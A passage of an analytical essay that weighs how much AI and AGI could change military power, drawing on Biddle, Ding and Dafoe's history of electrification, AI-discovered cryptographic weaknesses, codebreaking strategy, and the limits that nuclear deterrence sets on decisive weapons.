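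Plummer concludes that the military should use AI now for intelligence, logistics, training and administration, but should not reorganize around it yet. He agrees that AI has revolutionary potential, and would support a redesign once AI was reliable and decisive in combat. His advice is therefore mostly about timing, and is compatible with the view that AGI would transform war.

A skeptic could argue more broadly that if nearly every past announcement of a revolution was false or overstated, the next one probably is too. That is a reasonable starting point, but how far it applies to AGI depends on why the earlier announcements were wrong.

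Plummer's three examples failed for different reasons. Tactical nuclear weapons were politically unusable. The technology for Future Combat Systems never matured. Only the precision weapons of the 1990s clearly fit Biddle's explanation, since they worked but still depended on the skill of both armies. If AGI could supply that skill, the failure of the 1990s concepts would be weaker evidence about AGI. The other two failures would still be relevant, because governments might refuse to give AI control of weapons, or the systems might not be reliable enough for combat.

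A list of failed revolutions also leaves out the warnings that came true. Lacey cites Jan Bloch, who predicted mass slaughter and endless trench warfare around the turn of the twentieth century. Soldiers dismissed his six-volume study as fantasy. Bloch's case doesn't fully support either side, because he was right about what firepower would do to armies that attacked in the old way, but by 1918 armies had changed how they fought and could break through trench lines again.

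Believers should also be wary of claiming that this time is different, because advocates of the revolution in military affairs made a similar claim in the 1990s. They expected information technology to improve weapons and also to remove much of the uncertainty that makes judgment necessary. The case for AGI needs evidence that machines can exercise military judgment in the field, since defining AGI to include this ability does not show that any real system has it.

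Someone who is seriously unsure whether the old reason for failure still applies cannot keep using the historical failure rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the historical record suggests a 5 percent chance that an announced revolution is real. Someone gives even odds that AGI would supply the missing skill, and puts the chance of a revolution at 50 percent if it does and 5 percent if it doesn't. Their overall estimate should be 27.5 percent.

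An exercise could provide better evidence than the argument from history. The National Training Center could send two similar brigades against its resident force, one with AI planning and one without, and repeat the comparison with several pairs. The organizers would have to jam the networks and let the resident force feed the AI false information. If the brigades with AI began to win while the others kept losing, it would be hard to argue that an army's skill has to come from its people. If the brigades with AI received better plans but could not carry them out, Biddle's warning about buying technology while neglecting training would still apply to AI.

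## Military effects of AI that do not pass through battle

An exercise between brigades would show only what AI can do for an army in battle. AI could also make a country richer, or help it decode an enemy's messages or shut down the enemy's computers. A theory of land battle cannot predict how much these effects would matter. A few earlier technologies offer some guidance because they changed military power largely from outside the battlefield. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) uses electricity as its example and applies the lessons to AI.

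### Electricity's slow path into armies

A general-purpose technology spreads through the whole economy and changes many activities. It keeps improving for decades, and most of its benefits arrive only after people change other things to suit it. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained very little. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work. In the United States this took until the 1920s, about forty years after the first practical dynamos and light bulbs.

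Ding and Dafoe argue that a technology like electricity changes military power in many small ways, after a long delay, and partly through industry. By the First World War, electricity powered searchlights around harbors, carried orders by telegraph and radio, and let battleships fire their heavy guns together from one trigger. Some of its largest effects came away from battle. British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany secretly offered Mexico an alliance, and its contents helped bring the United States into the war in 1917.

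Few people foresaw this. Popular writers of the 1880s and 1890s expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who promoted electricity for decades, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever," though Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships that same year.

The industrial effect is harder to measure. Britain had 154 airplanes when the war began, and by the end its factories were building 30,000 a year. Cheap electricity and enormous wartime budgets both helped, and Ding and Dafoe do not separate their effects.

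Their evidence for the delay comes from tracing two inventions, radio and the electric firing of guns, through different services.

| Use of electricity | First military use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914, with gaps |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938, in Germany |
| Electric firing of British naval guns | Early 1870s | 1914, in half the battle fleet |
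| Electrically powered machine guns in the US Army | 1950s | 1960s |

The delays in the table range from about a decade to about forty years. They are longer if measured from the underlying discovery, such as Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888. The starting points are also a little arbitrary. For example, Ding and Dafoe pair the electric firing of guns with a motor invented in 1886, more than a decade after the British navy first fired guns electrically.

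The explanation for the delays is more convincing than the dates. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Armies also needed thousands of electricians, and civilian companies kept hiring the good ones away.

Ding and Dafoe infer that countries with a strong electrical industry gained the most. Their main example is Russia's defeat by Germany at Tannenberg in 1914. One of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders. Germany captured about 100,000 men. The Russian military had sponsored electrical research and trained scientists for years, but Russian industry relied on imported parts, which the war cut off.

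General backwardness might explain Russia's failure just as well. To check, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which have few non-military uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best designs matched foreign ones. This record makes backwardness a less likely explanation, but the evidence is one comparison between two countries. Russia may also have kept up in submarines simply because a submarine fleet needs far fewer trained people than the communications of a whole army.

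### Whether AI will be as slow

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s, when deep learning, the method behind today's language models, began to succeed. If AI followed electricity's timetable, its main military effects would arrive around the 2050s. They acknowledge that the wait may have shortened with each new general-purpose technology.

There are good reasons to expect AI to be faster than electrification, which was slow because people had to invent complementary machines, redesign organizations and train a new profession. AI can do some of that work itself, including some of the research that produces better AI. Progress in a single field can also be abrupt. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), language models went in one year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

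AI may also reduce the training that a new weapon requires. In the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, the defense editor of *The Economist*, says that an average Ukrainian drone pilot hits the target perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, and an elite one up to 75 percent. He says that when software steers the final approach, a pilot with about half an hour of training hits more than 80 percent of the time. The experienced pilots whom Watling interviewed in 2025 were much less impressed by such software, so Joshi's figure may apply to the best systems or the easiest targets.

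Horowitz, who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon under President Biden, is more cautious about the pace. He thinks people often confuse a technical breakthrough with a government's adoption of it. His example is Replicator, a program to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Moving about 0.05 percent of the defense budget to fund its first stage took more than 40 briefings to Congress, a process that better AI would not have shortened much. Joshi adds that Britain's Royal Air Force does not expect a viable autonomous fighter before 2040. Horowitz suspects that air forces underestimate how fast the software will improve, but he thinks they may be right about how long it takes to design and build an aircraft.

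Both men treat AI as a general-purpose technology. Horowitz thinks it is a mistake to look for the AI equivalent of the stealth bomber or the nuclear weapon. He expects AI to add to national power directly, through military uses, and indirectly, through economic growth that pays for armed forces. He also doubts that AGI will arrive at one recognizable moment. If it did amount to thousands of tireless Einsteins, he would expect discoveries in materials, batteries and ocean sensors, but he thinks nobody could predict which would come first. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, likewise expects AI's effect on the military balance to depend on organization, culture and doctrine as well as the technology.

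The speed of adoption will probably vary widely between uses. Adoption is slow when it requires new aircraft, new budgets or new habits, as in the Pentagon's staff offices, which were still barely automated in 2026. It can be very fast when the AI's output is what the military wants, such as a method for breaking a code. The 2050s are therefore a more plausible date for AI's full effect than for its first serious effect. Ding and Dafoe's forecast is also hard to test before then, because they expect some early uses and claim only that the most important effects will come late.

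### AI attacks on codes

Militaries use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove, through digital signatures, who sent them. An enemy who could forge these signatures could make a false order or a malicious software update look genuine.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards agency, NIST, was considering to protect against future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its security relied on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would permit an attack, but nobody had shown that HAWK's grid had one an attacker could use until Claude found it.

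The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, and one made the crucial idea work after another had rejected it. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

The attack halved HAWK's effective key size, so the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the same security. For the smallest version, the estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Recovering such a key would be expected to take three hours and 42 minutes on a large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Longer HAWK keys remained impractical to attack, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems.

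The lattice results of November 2026 concern a more important target, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These are the American standards meant to replace codes that a quantum computer could break, and they also rely on lattices. Anthropic's new attack is quasi-polynomial, which means that the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger. For a problem of size n = 1,024, for instance, a method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs 2¹⁰⁰, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 2¹⁰²⁴.

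Slower growth does not make the attack practical at the sizes people use. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from practical. The newer attack is impractical partly because its advantage grows with the size of each component of the code, whereas the standards gain strength by adding more components of the same size.

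The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards. It advised organizations to keep moving to the new codes and to design their systems so that a weakened code can be replaced quickly. The same research also helped defenders, because Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for codes based on lattices with less internal structure.

Another discovery, unlike either announcement, endangered codes in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American security agencies revealed on December 2 that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat," but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant codes immediately. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their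 researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own codes by several years, to the first half of 2027.

The companies have not published their methods or named the affected codes, so outsiders cannot judge how practical an attack would be. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two families of codes that protect much of the internet. Britain's cyber agency confirmed the discovery but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

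### Using the advantage before it disappears

Breaking a rival's codes would require little of the skill that Biddle studies, because decoding a message doesn't require troops to advance under fire. An army with poor sergeants could benefit from the decoded messages as much as one with good sergeants.

If AI found a way to break an enemy's codes, a military would still need people and organizations to exploit the discovery. They have to intercept the messages, recognize the few that matter, get them to someone who can act in time, and decide how much to reveal by acting. If a navy learns the positions of ten enemy submarines and sinks them all within a week, the enemy will probably suspect its codes and change them. If it sinks only three and makes the losses look like bad luck, it may be able to read messages for another year. AI could estimate how suspicious the enemy would become, but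 someone has to decide whether sinking three submarines now is worth more than reading the messages later.

Once defenders know about a weakness, they can remove it. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme 17 hours after the public announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum, though Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. Replacing a code that millions of devices already use takes much longer. Britain wants its most important systems to switch to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses it, but military equipment may be harder to update than a web browser.

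New codes also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already intercepted. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A convoy's position is worthless after a few days, but the name of a spy or the design of a submarine may still be valuable ten years later. Adapting by changing codes therefore removes only part of a codebreaker's advantage.

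Ordinary software has a similar problem on a larger scale. Anthropic says language models now find so many bugs that people struggle to check and repair them all. If AI finds 100 flaws a week in a company's software and its engineers can repair 20, 320 remain unrepaired after four weeks. An attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws and may need only one. Defenders can reduce this risk if they get the best models first, or if AI also writes and tests the repairs.

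Checking can be a bottleneck for attackers too. Claude took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it. A military would also find it hard to check any attack that it could not safely rehearse.

Horowitz warned in his interview against imagining "magic cyber weapons" that can break into any network at once. He spoke before the discoveries of 2026, which make it harder to doubt that AI can find serious flaws. But his warning also covered what comes after a flaw is found. His example is Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. It was probably the most successful attack of its kind, yet he calls it very hard to achieve.

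In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger (2025) argues that AGI would have no reliable way to cross an air gap, which separates a computer from outside networks. Air gaps are not perfect, since Stuxnet is generally thought to have reached its target on a USB drive. But a person had to carry the drive, and even a clever program would still need that kind of help.

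### What a decisive weapon could not decide

Weisiger thinks even overwhelming military superiority would achieve less than many forecasts of AGI suggest. Nuclear weapons are the clearest obstacle. As long as hiding them is easier than finding them, and one successful nuclear attack could cause intolerable harm, no sensible leader would try to disarm a nuclear power by force.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong this argument is. If a country has 100 hidden nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, there is still a 63 percent chance that at least one survives. Even if the attacker's chance of destroying each weapon is 99.9 percent, the chance that at least one survives is almost 10 percent.

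Weisiger's argument is weaker if the chances of finding each submarine are not independent, because a single discovery in ocean sensing might expose them all at once. Horowitz lists new ways of countering submarines among the breakthroughs AGI could bring. The attacker would still have to trust a system it could never fully test, and a country that feared such a discovery could build different weapons or hide them elsewhere. Weisiger's conclusion seems reasonable for now, but like Biddle's conclusion about land warfare, it depends on hiding remaining easier than finding.

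Weisiger also argues that military victory often fails to produce the political result the winner wanted. A lack of firepower does not explain why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. Better propaganda would not necessarily have helped, since even the best-written message does not persuade people to act against their core interests, and people might resist harder if they suspected that an AI had written it. Nuclear powers have also often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons.

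How much this limits AGI depends on what the winner wants. Governing Afghanistan required the cooperation of millions of Afghans. Expelling Iraq from Kuwait in 1991 required much less from the Iraqis, and the Coalition succeeded. A country that used AI to sink an invasion fleet might likewise get what it wanted. The American record also comes from a democracy that grew tired of losing lives and spending money on its wars. Machines could reduce an occupier's deaths and spending, and a ruler who did not care about consent might sustain an occupation for longer. Such an occupation would still control the population by force rather than persuade it to accept a new government.

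Weisiger concludes that countries have less reason than they may think to race for AGI or attack a rival that is close to it. Horowitz is also skeptical of such an attack, because the attacker would have to believe that AGI was a finish line, that coming second was worthless, and that it knew what to strike and when. Weisiger recognizes that leaders who believed exaggerated forecasts could still start a war over them.

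### Which forecasts Biddle's evidence can test

Biddle's evidence counts most directly against forecasts that faster or more accurate weapons alone will rout a skilled army. Such forecasts are about land battles and rest on the same inference from equipment to victory that failed at Goodwood.

His evidence bears more narrowly on forecasts of economic growth. If AI let one country produce ten times as many weapons as its rival, Goodwood would be a reason to doubt that those weapons guaranteed a breakthrough, but not to doubt the growth itself or its value in a long war. Germany broke through in March 1918 but still could not match its enemies' reserves. Growth could also pay for better training.

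Biddle's cases are not evidence against forecasts that AI will break codes, disable computer networks or find nuclear submarines. Someone who doubts those forecasts needs evidence from cryptography, computer security or ocean physics. His finding that enemies adapt is a useful analogy, but the time they need can vary widely. Al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan learned to hide from American aircraft within weeks, while Britain has allowed until the end of 2030 to replace the codes in its most important systems.
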